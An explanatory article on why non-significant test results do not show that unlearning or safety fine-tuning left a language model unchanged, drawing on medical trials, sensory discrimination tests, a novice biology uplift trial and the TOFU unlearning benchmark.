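# Non-significant test results as evidence that unlearning or safety fine-tuning left a model's outputs unchanged

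## What a non-significant difference says, and the two claims made from it

Developers who alter a language model often want to show that it behaves like some other model. They ask both models questions, run a statistical test on the answers, find no significant difference and conclude that the two are the same. Statisticians have objected to that conclusion for decades. A test can fail to find a difference because there is none worth mentioning or because the test was too weak to detect one, and a non-significant result alone doesn't show which is true. Drug researchers faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did, as did food companies that used tasting panels to compare old and new recipes.

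AI researchers use this inference mainly to argue that a model has forgotten part of its training data or that safety training has left a model's other abilities unchanged.

### Two claims of sameness

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that some of its training data no longer influences it. Privacy law can oblige a company to delete a person's data, and copyright holders have sued over works used in training. The data to remove make up the forget set, and the rest of the training data make up the retain set. The original model was trained on both, and an unlearning method alters it to produce the unlearned model. Training from scratch on the retain set alone produces the retrained model. Retraining a large model for every request is too expensive, so the retrained model serves mostly as a research standard for how a model behaves when it was never trained on the forget set.

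Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that only a match with this standard should be called "unlearning". Their definition compares distributions of models, because training involves chance and the same procedure run twice gives slightly different models. Unlearning is exact when the unlearned models follow the same distribution as the retrained ones. It is approximate when the distance between the two distributions on a chosen measure is within a stated tolerance. A model does not qualify merely by refusing questions about a topic, though many papers call this unlearning too. *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) likewise gives statistical indistinguishability from a retrained model as a widely used definition of success.

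The first claim is "forgotten", meaning that the unlearned model matches the retrained model on the forget set. *Nullify* (2026) makes this claim about its method, which steers a model's internal activations without further training. The paper concludes from two non-significant tests that the method "restores the distributional indistinguishability" from the retrained model.

Safety fine-tuning is further training meant to change how a model handles harmful requests, typically so that it refuses them, while leaving other behaviour alone. The second claim is that the fine-tuned model is "unchanged", meaning that it matches the original model except on harmful requests. For example, *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that updates only 1% of a model's parameters, and calls the resulting scores in mathematics,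 general knowledge and programming "nearly identical" to the base model's.

"Unchanged" should not be the default assumption. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines a "safety tax" as the general performance lost through safety fine-tuning, and treats some loss as inevitable. How small a loss must be to count as no change is a matter of judgement. *PsychoSafe* (2026), which trained a model to refuse in a more psychologically informed way, found a drop of about 4 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The paper describes the drop as slight and the better refusals as worth it, but someone using the model for its general knowledge might disagree.

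### One comparison, worked through

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 exam questions correctly before a safety fine-tune, and 62 of 100 new ones after it. The model may have become worse, or the second set of questions may have been harder.

A significance test starts by assuming a null hypothesis. Here it is the no-difference null, that both models would score the same over all questions of this kind. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the null is true. For 70 against 62 it is about 0.23, so luck alone would produce a gap of 8 points or more nearly a quarter of the time. The tester chooses a significance level beforehand, usually 0.05, and rejects the null only if the p-value is below it. Since 0.23 is above 0.05, the tester does not reject the null, and the result is non-significant.

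A p-value is calculated by assuming that the models are the same, so it cannot also measure how likely that is. Reading 0.23, or the much higher 0.96 and 0.58 in *Nullify*, as the probability that the models are the same is therefore a mistake. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016), a guide to such misreadings, attributes them partly to the concepts themselves, which have no interpretation that is at once simple, intuitive, correct and foolproof.

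A test can go wrong in two ways. It can reject the null hypothesis when the models do not differ, which is a false alarm, or type I error. The significance level caps how often this happens. It can also fail to reject the null when the models do differ, which is a miss, or type II error. Power is the probability of avoiding a miss when the models differ by a stated amount. The amount has to be stated because the same test has more power against larger differences. If the fine-tune had cut the model's accuracy from 70% to 60%, a comparison with 100 questions on each side would be significant only about 32% of the time.

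Asking more questions raises the test's power. In most research this discourages weak tests, because a scientist who hopes to find an effect has good reason to run a large study. A developer who hopes to find no difference has the opposite incentive, because small, noisy tests are the least likely to detect one.

A confidence interval makes the weakness clear. In the example, the 95% interval runs from roughly a 5-point gain to a 21-point loss. Over many repetitions, the procedure that produces these intervals would capture the true difference 95% of the time. "No significant difference (p = 0.23)" describes the same data but sounds more reassuring. The choice of format seems to affect what readers conclude. A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found that people who see intervals are less likely to declare an effect present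 or absent, although many of them then overstate how certain the interval is.

(The calculation treats the two sets of questions as separate samples. When both models answer the same questions, a paired test uses only the questions on which one is right and the other wrong, and it usually has more power.)

### Absence of evidence

The best-known statement of the problem is Altman and Bland's one-page note in the *British Medical Journal*, *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (1995). They objected to calling a trial "negative" when its p-value was above 0.05, because the word suggests that the trial has shown the treatments to be equal, when usually it has only failed to find a difference.

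Their argument depends on trials tending to be small. They cite a review of 71 trials with non-significant results from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Only 30% of those trials had enough patients for a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference in effectiveness. Their strongest example is a trial comparing two treatments for bleeding veins, the drug octreotide and an injection procedure called sclerotherapy. The investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which gave the trial a 5% chance of reaching significance even if a clinically worthwhile difference existed. The investigators still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included a difference of 20 percentage points in cure rates.

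This error can have serious consequences. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack had reached significance, but reviewers who pooled all 24 found a clear 22% reduction in mortality. Altman and Bland blame the non-significant results for doctors' long delay in recognizing the benefit of streptokinase, the main drug.

Researchers still make this mistake after thirty years of such warnings. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) read the discussion sections of 599 articles from ten psychology journals, published in 2009, 2015 and 2021. They estimate that between 76% and 85% of articles that discuss a non-significant finding treat it as showing no effect. Only 4% to 8% mention that the effect might exist and the study missed it. The exact figures are uncertain because two coders working independently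 agreed on whether a statement was a misreading only 79% of the time, and the lead authors settled the rest. The estimated odds of the error in 2021 were 0.78 times those in 2009, with an interval from 0.48 to 1.28. This change is not significant, but that doesn't show that the error stayed equally common.

Economists do much the same. *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* found that over 72% of abstracts in leading journals that report a non-significant estimate present it as the lack of a meaningful relationship. In the life sciences, a paper in *PNAS* in August 2026 estimated that about half of research papers and conference talks contain this misreading. Jakub Tomek, a co-author, told Times Higher Education in *‘Flawed’ use of non-significant data ‘killing further research’* (2026) that "we did not detect a significant difference" becomes "there was no difference" once other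 papers start citing it. A reader objected that trained scientists look at the numbers and not at the phrasing. Tomek replied that later papers repeat the phrasing without the numbers.

Machine learning developers often make a similar claim when they compress a model, for instance by storing its parameters with fewer bits, and then announce that the small model is as good as the large one. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 such claims from method papers, model cards and vendors' documentation. None came with a limit, set in advance, on how large a difference would still count as equivalent. Singh does not call any of the claims false, and they may all be true, but without such a limit readers have no standard to judge them by.

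### When a failure to find a difference carries weight

Discarding every non-significant result would be just as wrong. Browner and Newman (1987), in *Are All Significant P Values Created Equal?*, compared a study's power to a diagnostic test's sensitivity, which is the chance of a positive result when the disease is present. A negative test result is strong evidence against the disease only if the test is highly sensitive. Likewise, a non-significant result is strong evidence against an effect only if the study had high power to detect it.

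The analogy also supplies a number. If two models do not differ, a test at the 0.05 level comes out non-significant 95% of the time. If they differ by some amount *d*, it comes out non-significant with probability one minus its power at *d*. Dividing the first by the second gives the weight of the result:

weight for "no difference" over "a difference of *d*" = (1 − significance level) / (1 − power at *d*)

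Held, Balabdaoui and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Evidentiary Value and Sample Size of Adaptive Designs*, set out the same ratio the other way up, as the weight for a difference. At 20% power the weight for "no difference" is about 1.2, which is next to nothing. At 90% power it is 9.5. For the exam with 100 questions on each side, everything depends on which fall in accuracy the tester has in mind:

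| True fall, from 70% correct | Power | Weight for "no difference" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 12% | 1.1 |
| 10 points | 32% | 1.4 |
| 15 points | 59% | 2.3 |
| 20 points | 83% | 5.5 |

The octreotide trial's power was 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate, so the weight of its non-significant result is exactly 1. That result provided no evidence on the question the investigators set out to answer.

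If the tester doesn't specify *d*, the alternative is only that the models differ somehow. That includes differences so small that the test would almost never detect them, and against those the weight is again about 1. *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses* (2009) also concludes, more formally, that a failure to reject supports the null only very weakly against an alternative of unspecified size. So when "no significant difference" is reported without *d* and the test's power is unknown, readers can't tell how strong the evidence is.

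As Held and colleagues point out, the ratio multiplies the prior odds, so even a high ratio only shifts the odds a reader started with. A reader who began undecided between "no difference" and "a difference of *d*" would give "no difference" a probability of about 54% after a non-significant test with 20% power, and about 90% after one with 90% power. The probability would be much lower for a reader who began by thinking a difference very likely, as the idea of a safety tax would suggest.

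Greenland (2012), in *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null*, pointed out that a test can have 90% power and return a non-significant result while the data still favour the alternative. Mayo (2016) gives an example in which a test asks whether a mean exceeds 12. The test calls any observed mean above 12.4 significant, and it has 84% power if the true mean is 12.6. The observed mean is 12.35, which is not significant, and by the formula that result favours 12 over 12.6 by about six to one. But 12.35 is closer to 12.6 than to 12, and its likelihood favours 12.6 by about two to one. Similarly, in the exam example, a drop of 8 points is closer to a true fall of 10 than to no fall. The formula uses only the verdict and the power, so it is better to use the scores themselves when they are available.

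Mayo replies to Greenland that power analysis, done properly, never justified concluding that a difference is zero. She quotes the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who in 1988 told researchers to choose in advance a difference small enough to neglect, and to run a study large enough to have high power to detect it. If the result is then non-significant, they may conclude that the true difference is no larger than that. An equivalence test, usually TOST (two one-sided tests), supports the same conclusion more directly by making "the difference is at least this large" the hypothesis to reject. Mayo adds that when a test has low power to detect negligible differences, a researcher can still rule out larger differences that it would probably have detected. With 100 questions on each side, that means a fall of about 20 points, so the developer in the example may say that the fine-tune probably lowered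 the model's accuracy by less than 20 points, but not that it left the model unchanged.

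## Tests in which a panel tries to tell two things apart

Food companies change their recipes when an ingredient becomes expensive or a supplier closes, and they usually hope that customers won't notice. To check, they run a discrimination test, in which a panel of assessors tries to tell the new product from the old one. If the panel fails, the company may conclude that the products taste the same, which is like claiming that a model's outputs are unchanged. Sensory scientists, who measure how people perceive products, have argued about that conclusion for at least twenty years, and one of their main standards dropped it only in 2025.

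### Four tests and their guessing rates

In a triangle test, each assessor receives three coded samples, two of one product and one of the other, and has to pick the odd one out. Under the rules in ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Sensory Analysis* (2018), from an international standards organization, assessors may not answer "no difference". Anyone who perceives none has to guess. The rule is useful because the tester knows how often a guesser will be right. Other tests use other arrangements:

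| Test | What each assessor receives | Task | Correct by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | Three coded samples, two of them alike | Pick the odd one out | 1/3 |
| Duo-trio | A labelled reference and two coded samples | Pick the sample that matches the reference | 1/2 |
| ABX | Both products, labelled A and B, and an unknown X | Decide whether X is A or B | 1/2 |
| Tetrad | Four coded samples, two of each product | Sort them into two matching pairs | 1/3 |

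Audio engineers use ABX tests to check whether listeners can tell a compressed recording from the original. In the tetrad test, a panelist sorts four samples into two pairs. There are three ways to do this, so a guesser succeeds a third of the time.

In all four tests, the null hypothesis of no difference is that every assessor guessed. If many more answers are correct than guessing would produce, the tester rejects the null and concludes that at least some people can tell the products apart. Otherwise, the tester still hasn't shown that everyone guessed. ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2004), the international standard for the duo-trio test, states in a footnote that nobody can prove two products are identical, but a tester can show that any difference is too small to matter in practice. ISO calls such products "similar", meaning that a company could use one in place of the other.

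### From correct answers to discriminators

A panel's score mixes people who perceived the difference with people who guessed well. The usual way to separate them is to assume that the population contains only two kinds of assessor. Discriminators always perceive the difference and answer correctly, and everyone else always guesses. In a triangle test the guessers are right a third of the time, so:

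chance of a correct answer = proportion of discriminators + (1 − proportion of discriminators) × 1/3

= 1/3 + (2/3) × proportion of discriminators

For example, if 20% of people are discriminators, a panel of 30 contains about six of them. The other 24 guess, and about eight guess correctly, which makes about 14 correct answers. *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR* (Christensen, 2023) gives the general version, which replaces 1/3 with each test's own guessing rate. In a duo-trio test, the chance of a correct answer is 1/2 plus half the proportion of discriminators.

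If all 30 assessors in a triangle test guess, the expected number of correct answers is 10. The chance of 14 or more is about 9%, and the chance of 15 or more is about 4%, so a result needs at least 15 correct answers to be significant at the 5% level. *Triangle Test for Difference*, a table from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives the same figure.

When 20% of people can taste the difference, the expected score for a panel this small is 14, one short of significance, and the test misses the difference 57% of the time. The table below shows how the risk of a miss changes with that percentage. The panel sizes in the last column come from ASTM.

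| Proportion of discriminators | Expected correct answers out of 30 | Chance that a panel of 30 misses the difference | Assessors needed for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 82% | 447 |
| 20% | 14 | 57% | 117 |
| 30% | 16 | 29% | 53 |
| 40% | 18 | 10% | 30 |
| 50% | 20 | 2% | 20 |

A panel of 30 reliably detects a difference only when at least about two people in five can tell the products apart. Halving that proportion roughly quadruples the number of panelists the tester needs.

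(A common approximation gives 113 assessors instead of 117 for the 20% row. The two differ because the threshold moves in whole answers, so power rises unevenly as the panel grows. In one of Christensen's examples, power falls from 80% with 297 assessors to 77% with 300.)

Even if exactly 10 of the 30 assessors answer correctly, the number expected from pure guessing, a company can't conclude that nobody noticed the difference. The confidence interval formula in ASTM's standard gives an upper limit of 21% discriminators, and an exact calculation gives 25%, so as many as one customer in five could be tasting the difference. A score of 10 is only three times as likely with no discriminators as with 20% discriminators.

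Many panels have been even smaller. In FAO's *Practical example of the application of the simple triangular test*, taken from a 1983 ISO standard, a manufacturer wants to know whether a new formulation will be similar to the old one and has 12 assessors available. Eight answer correctly, just enough for significance, so the manufacturer learns that the products differ. The manufacturer would have learned very little from seven correct answers, because a panel of 12 misses the difference 86% of the time when 20% of people can perceive it, and 37% of the time even when half of them can.

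### The power approach

One response to this problem is to choose a panel large enough to make a miss unlikely and then treat a non-significant result as evidence of similarity. Sensory scientists call this the power approach. ASTM's 2018 standard sets it out in three steps:

1. The tester chooses the largest proportion of discriminators that would be acceptable, and the acceptable risks of a false alarm and of a miss.
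2. The tester looks up how many assessors these choices require.
3. The panel tastes the samples. If the number of correct answers reaches the threshold for significance, the products differ. If it falls short, the tester concludes that they are "sufficiently similar".

ASTM's argument for this is that the samples, the question and the way answers are counted stay the same whatever the tester hopes to find. A tester looking for a difference mainly wants to avoid false alarms. One looking for similarity mainly wants to avoid misses, and so sets a lower risk of a miss and recruits more people. ASTM suggests 18 to 36 assessors for detecting a difference and 42 to 78 for showing similarity.

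This is reasonable and closely follows Cohen's advice on power analysis. If a company will accept up to 30% of customers being able to tell the products apart, a 5% risk of a miss and a 10% risk of a false alarm, ASTM's table gives a panel of 54. If the true proportion were 30%, this panel would return a non-significant result only about 4% of the time, so such a result is good evidence that the proportion is lower.

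With 54 assessors, the power approach gives the same result as a test designed to show similarity, with the null hypothesis "at least 30% are discriminators". In both, the product passes if 22 or fewer assessors answer correctly.

The two approaches stop agreeing when the panel is larger than the minimum in ASTM's table, which ASTM allows. With 540 assessors, the product passes under the power approach if there are at most 194 correct answers, and passes the similarity test if there are at most 268. If 10% of people are discriminators, which is well within the company's limit, the expected number of correct answers is 216. The product would then almost always pass the similarity test and almost always fail under the power approach.

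Bi (2005), in *Similarity testing in sensory and consumer research*, argued that a test meant to show similarity should not use "no difference" as its null hypothesis. In his simulations, when 10% of assessors could tell the products apart, the power approach confirmed similarity 49% of the time with 54 assessors and 2% of the time with 540. Castura (2010), in *Best practices in sensory equivalence testing*, wrote separate code for the same test and found 60% and 3%. An exact calculation for the smaller panel also gives 60%. Castura found that the pass rate also fell in the duo-trio test, from 63% with 96 assessors to 3% with 960.

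Castura worked for Compusense, a company that makes software for sensory testing. In a slide presentation, Castura, in *Equivalence Tests and Non-inferiority Tests for Sensory Applications*, extended the simulations to a range of true differences. The limit was again 30% discriminators, now with a 5% risk of each kind of error, for which ASTM's table gives 66 assessors:

| True proportion of discriminators | Declared similar, 66 assessors | Declared similar, 660 assessors |
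|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 0% |
| 20% | 28% | 0% |
| 10% | 71% | 2% |
| 5% | 86% | 41% |
| 0% | 95% | 95% |

In the first row, a product at the limit passes the planned panel only 5% of the time, as ASTM intended, which supports the approach's defenders. The rows below it support the critics, because all those products are better than the company requires, yet most of them fail when there is ten times as much evidence. Castura attributes this to the test still comparing the score with 0%, even though the tester chose a limit of 30%. A large panel is good at detecting a harmless 10%, and under the power approach each detection is a failure.

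When the data are poor, the same flaw makes it easier for a product that differs to pass as similar. If only 30 of the 54 assessors turn up and the tester adjusts the threshold to match, a product with 30% discriminators passes 18% of the time instead of 4%. Tiredness and inattention have a similar effect, because they turn discriminators into guessers. As Castura points out, whether products that differ count as similar can depend on how noisy the measurements are.

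A company that follows ASTM's rules can't exploit this by recruiting too few people, so its main risk is rejecting good products. The danger is greater for people who copy only the last step and treat a non-significant result as evidence of similarity without first setting a limit or choosing a panel size.

Standards have gradually moved away from the power approach. ISO's 2004 duo-trio standard already had separate tables for showing difference and showing similarity, and the maximum number of correct answers for similarity depends on the chosen limit. But *Equivalence and non‐inferiority tests using replicated discrimination and preference data* (2023) still described inferring equivalence from a non-significant difference test as common and "heavily flawed". Under ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Sensory Analysis* (2025), a tester who wants to show similarity must now reject the assumption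 that the products are meaningfully different. ASTM made the same change to its duo-trio standard.

A test with the null reversed still needs a large panel. Christensen considers a duo-trio test with 100 assessors and a limit of one-third on the share of people who can tell the products apart. If nobody can, the products pass 96% of the time. If 20% can, which is within the limit, they pass only 38% of the time. With the null reversed, however, recruiting more assessors helps acceptable products pass.

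### Using a panel to compare two models

A developer could use a triangle test to check whether safety fine-tuning changed a model's answers. A judge, either a person or another language model, would read three answers to the same harmless prompt, two from the original model and one from the fine-tuned model, and pick the odd one out. The arithmetic does not depend on taste, and ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2021), the current international standard for the triangle test, extends the method beyond food and drink.

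A fine-tune may change only some answers. Suppose that it noticeably alters 5% of them, and that the judge spots every alteration and guesses on the rest. The judge should then be right 36.7% of the time, instead of the 33.3% expected from guessing alone. Detecting that difference with 90% power takes roughly 1,750 prompts. A developer who tries 100 prompts and finds that the judge "couldn't tell the models apart" has learned almost nothing about changes of this size.

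Language models also tend to give different answers when someone asks the same question twice. ASTM restricts the triangle test to homogeneous products, and recommends another method if people can often distinguish two samples of the same product. Two answers from the original model may differ in length, structure and even conclusion, so the judge may pick one of them as the odd one out. This pulls the score towards one-third and makes the models look more alike than they are.

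#### Judges who guess

A judge that doesn't compare the samples can produce the same result. ASTM has testers use all six possible orders of the samples equally often, so that position doesn't indicate which sample is the odd one. A model judge that always picks the first answer will then be right exactly a third of the time, and a tester who looks only at the total number of correct answers can't distinguish it from a judge that read carefully and found no difference. The same is true of a person who clicks at random to finish sooner.

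Careless judges help a developer who hopes to find no difference. If 20% of judges can tell the outputs apart when they try, but half of the panel isn't really trying, the share who do so falls to 10%, and the number of judges needed for 90% power grows from 117 to 447.

#### Repeated judgements

Recruiting 400 people is expensive, so testers are tempted to ask a few assessors many times. Under ISO's duo-trio standard, if 12 assessors each complete three tests, for example, a tester may treat the results as 36 independent answers when testing for a difference, but not when testing for similarity.

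Christensen explains that under the null hypothesis of no difference, everyone is guessing, so it doesn't matter which assessor gave which answer. A similarity test instead assumes that some people can perceive the difference. People vary in how well they perceive it, so three answers from one person are likely to be right or wrong together. Treating those answers as independent makes the evidence for similarity look stronger than it is.

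If 20% of people can tell the two things apart, a random panel of 12 has about a 7% chance of including none of them, however many tests each member completes. For a panel of 36 different people, the chance is 0.03%.

A thousand comparisons by a single model judge can show precisely how often that judge detects a difference, but not how often other models or people would. Repeating the same comparison adds even less, because a model judge set to answer without randomness will usually give the same answer again. *Equivalence and non‐inferiority tests using replicated discrimination and preference data* provides a test that allows for differences between assessors, with only a moderate loss of power as long as no assessor repeats the task too many times. The test needs several assessors, however, and the study design has to account for the clustering of answers by assessor from the start.

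#### Insensitive judges

The proportion of discriminators also depends on what the judges know and what the tester asks them. ASTM expects experienced assessors to find more differences. It suggests choosing people of unknown ability to represent ordinary consumers, and people of proven ability to protect a product's quality. For a safety fine-tune, a panel of unknown ability can support a claim about what typical users would notice, but finding out whether the model has changed at all requires a panel of proven ability.

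The question assessors are asked can greatly change the proportion of discriminators. Christensen compares the triangle test with a test that also uses three samples and has the same guessing rate, but in which the tester names the quality to judge, for instance by asking which sample is sweetest. Both he and ASTM relate the proportion of discriminators to *d′* (d-prime), the size of a difference relative to the noise in people's perception. The same difference between products, a *d′* of about 1.1, corresponds to 50% discriminators when assessors know what to look for, but only about 15% in a triangle test, which is harder because assessors have to work out which of many possible differences matters.

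The meaning of "20% discriminators" therefore depends on the test that produced it, and a limit set for one kind of test shouldn't be used for another. Critics also object to the model's division of assessors into two kinds. Christensen considers it almost always unreasonable, since most people probably notice a subtle difference sometimes and miss it at other times. The 2021 ISO standard adds guidance on the alternative model, which treats perception as noisy and uses *d′* instead of the proportion of discriminators.

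Telling a model judge to look for unnecessary refusals should therefore make it better at detecting them, but may also make it worse at noticing anything else. ASTM gives the same warning about training a panel to recognize a particular off-flavour. A developer who reports that judges found no difference should at least say what the judges were looking for, and show with a positive control (a comparison with a known difference) that they could have found it.

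### A trial with 153 novices

Some safety claims are about whether access to a model changes what people can do. Researchers test these claims by giving the model to one group and not to another. Participants aren't trying to spot a difference, as a panel would be, but non-significant results have the same problem.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether they completed the three core tasks.

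Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%; p = 0.759). Someone could cite that p-value alone as evidence that the models gave novices no help.

Hong and colleagues estimate that people with language models were 0.79 times as likely to succeed as people without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with language models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

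The trial did not rule out the relative improvement it was designed to detect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them, a ratio of 2.1. A separate group of experts and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%, a ratio of 2.3. Both ratios lie inside the interval.

The tasks were much harder than expected, so very few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues describe the trial as underpowered. They calculated afterwards that it had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, and 73% power to detect a tripling. By the formula in the previous section, the non-significant result favours "no difference" over a doubling by about 1.5 to one, and over a tripling by about 3.5 to one.

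The result is more informative in percentage points. A rough 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from a 9-point fall to a 6-point gain, far short of the 22-point gain in the original plan. This gives a fairly clear answer about whether most novices could complete the work with help from a mid-2025 model, but not about whether such help could make a rare ability two or three times as common.

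Other results from the trial suggest some benefit. The group with language models had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In cell culture, 69% of that group succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without language models (p = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, a significant difference. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that a language model would make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Still, it gives a probability of about 86% that the models helped, even though the trial found "no significant difference".

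## The unlearning benchmark that scores forgetting by a p-value

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) introduced *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a standard unlearning benchmark that scores a method's forgetting by a p-value, with higher values counting as better. This scoring treats a non-significant result as proof of sameness. Researchers who make that inference usually do so in the write-up, after the test.

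### How TOFU calculates forget quality

Maini and colleagues needed facts that were not in any existing model's training data, so they used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. The original model is a language model fine-tuned on all 4,000 pairs. The forget set covers two, ten or 20 of the authors, which is 40, 200 or 400 pairs (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). The retrained model is fine-tuned only on the pairs about the remaining authors. Producing it takes little compute, because the developer repeats a short fine-tune rather than the language model's whole training.

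The benchmark then measures how much a model still knows. A model may stop reciting an answer but still consider it more likely than a false one, so checking what the model writes isn't enough. Maini and colleagues instead compare the probabilities that the model gives to a paraphrase of the right answer and to five wrong answers in the same style. One question asks which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in. The right answer is historical fiction, and one of the wrong answers is romance. For each question, the truth ratio is:

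truth ratio = average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) over the five wrong answers / P(paraphrased right answer)^(1/length)

P is the probability of an answer given the question, and length is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in that answer. Without the power 1/length, long answers would look improbable just because they are long. If the wrong answers average 0.3 on this scale and the right one gets 0.6, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio well below 1 means the model favours the right answer, and a model that was not trained on text about the author should usually have a ratio closer to 1. In *Nullify*, for example, the original model's ratios cluster between 0.56 and 0.58, and the retrained model's centre on about 0.9.

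The tester calculates the ratio for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained one. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the two lists of ratios. Suppose 60% of the unlearned model's ratios are 0.8 or lower, but only 45% of the retrained model's are. The gap at 0.8 is then 0.15. The test measures this gap at every possible cut-off, and its statistic, *D*, is the largest gap. *D* is 0 if the two lists match and 1 if they don't overlap. Maini and colleagues chose this test because a comparison of averages could miss other differences between the distributions.

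The null hypothesis is that both lists come from the same distribution. The test converts *D* into a p-value, which is the forget quality. Maini and colleagues interpret a high value as "strong forgetting" and a low one as a sign of poor unlearning and a privacy leak. They also describe the score as a measure of confidence that the two distributions are the same, but a p-value cannot measure that.

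### The same gap with 40 questions and with 400

When each model answers *n* questions, the p-value is roughly:

p ≈ 2 exp(−*n* *D*²)

The score therefore depends on both the number of questions and the size of the difference. The approximation is close for small p-values, and the table below gives exact p-values.

| Gap between the models (*D*) | p with 40 questions | p with 200 questions | p with 400 questions |
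|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.0006 | 0.0000002 |

A gap of 0.15 gets a high score on the smallest forget set and a very low one on the largest. If the pass mark is a p-value of 0.05, a method can pass with a gap of up to 0.30 on 40 questions, 0.135 on 200 and 0.095 on 400. A developer whose method fails when tested on ten authors might therefore get a pass by testing it on only two.

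Maini and colleagues ran checks on their score that show the same effect in real models. They compared the retrained models with the original model, which had unlearned nothing, and with the pretrained model, which had never seen any of the invented authors. They published only the p-values, but each one corresponds to a particular *D*:

| Model compared with the retrained one | 1% split | 5% split | 10% split |
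|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | *D* = 0.45, p = 0.0005 | *D* = 0.41, p = 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | *D* = 0.38, p = 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Pretrained model | *D* = 0.25, p = 0.17 | *D* = 0.145, p = 0.03 | *D* = 0.147, p = 0.003 |

(For the 10% split, the published p-values fit a test on 300 questions, not 400.)

The original model's gap shrinks slightly from left to right, while its p-value falls by more than 15 orders of magnitude. The pretrained model's results are a bigger problem for TOFU. This model was never trained on the invented authors, so Maini and colleagues expected a high p-value on every split, and they report that the test cannot distinguish it from the retrained models. By the 0.05 standard, though, it passes only on the 1% split, where its gap is largest. On the other two splits, it would count as leaking private information even though it has nothing to forget. The likely reason is that the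 retrained model, unlike the pretrained one, was trained on at least 180 other invented authors and learned what answers about them look like.

### From methods that failed to methods that pass

None of this did much harm in 2024, because the methods failed. Maini and colleagues tried four on two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5. The simplest, gradient ascent, trains a model to make the answers in the forget set less likely. On the 1% split, no method reached a p-value of 0.05, even when the unlearning ran twice as long. With only 40 questions, a model fails only if the gap is at least 0.325, so these models clearly differed from the retrained one. On the 5% split, some versions scored well, but they had lost much of their general ability.

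TOFU's main conclusion, that these methods didn't work, therefore rested on low p-values, which can support that conclusion. The inference became weak when later methods started to pass the test and researchers took high p-values as evidence of forgetting.

*Nullify*'s scores were 0.96 on the 5% split and 0.58 on the 10% split, but its gaps from the retrained model were about the same, at 0.05 and 0.055. Someone comparing the scores would think it did much worse on the larger split.

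*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) tests GUARD-IT, a method that leaves the model's parameters unchanged and redirects its internal activations whenever a question resembles the forget set. On the 1% split, GUARD-IT scored 0.77 with a 1-billion-parameter model and 0.92 with a 3-billion-parameter model, which the paper describes as passing TOFU's threshold "by a wide margin". On the 5% split, it clearly failed, with scores of 0.0014 and 0.0043.

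The gaps changed much less than the scores, growing from 0.15 to 0.19 in the smaller model and from 0.125 to 0.175 in the larger one. GUARD-IT matched the retrained model less closely on the 5% split, but with 40 questions a gap of 0.19 would have given a p-value between 0.4 and 0.6 and passed easily.

Turani and colleagues explain that five times as many questions gave the test more power, and acknowledge in an appendix that forget quality "measures detectability rather than magnitude". By that account, 0.92 on the small split means only that 40 questions were too few to detect whatever difference there was.

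Very different models can also get equal scores. GRUN-NPO, a rival method in the same paper, scored 0.58 on the 1% split with the 3-billion-parameter model, the same as *Nullify*'s score on the 10% split. But the 1% split has only 40 questions, so 0.58 there corresponds to a gap of 0.175, more than three times as large as *Nullify*'s. GRUN-NPO's answers about the forgotten authors were also mostly gibberish. A classifier gave them, on average, a 7% probability of being clean text.

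Maini and colleagues had warned that a model producing gibberish might score well, since it may assign equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers. As a safeguard, they used a second score, model utility, which measures performance on the retained authors, real authors and general knowledge. They expected broken models to do badly on it. GRUN-NPO, however, intervenes only when a question seems to concern the forget set. After unlearning, the model's utility was still 0.67, so the model passed on both scores even though it wrote nonsense about the people it was meant to forget.

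### Luck among the high scores

Even with the number of questions fixed, a higher p-value doesn't always mean better forgetting. If the null hypothesis is true and the two samples are independent, a p-value is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A perfect unlearning method would then score below 0.5 about half the time. The retrained model scores 1.00 in benchmark tables because it is compared with itself.

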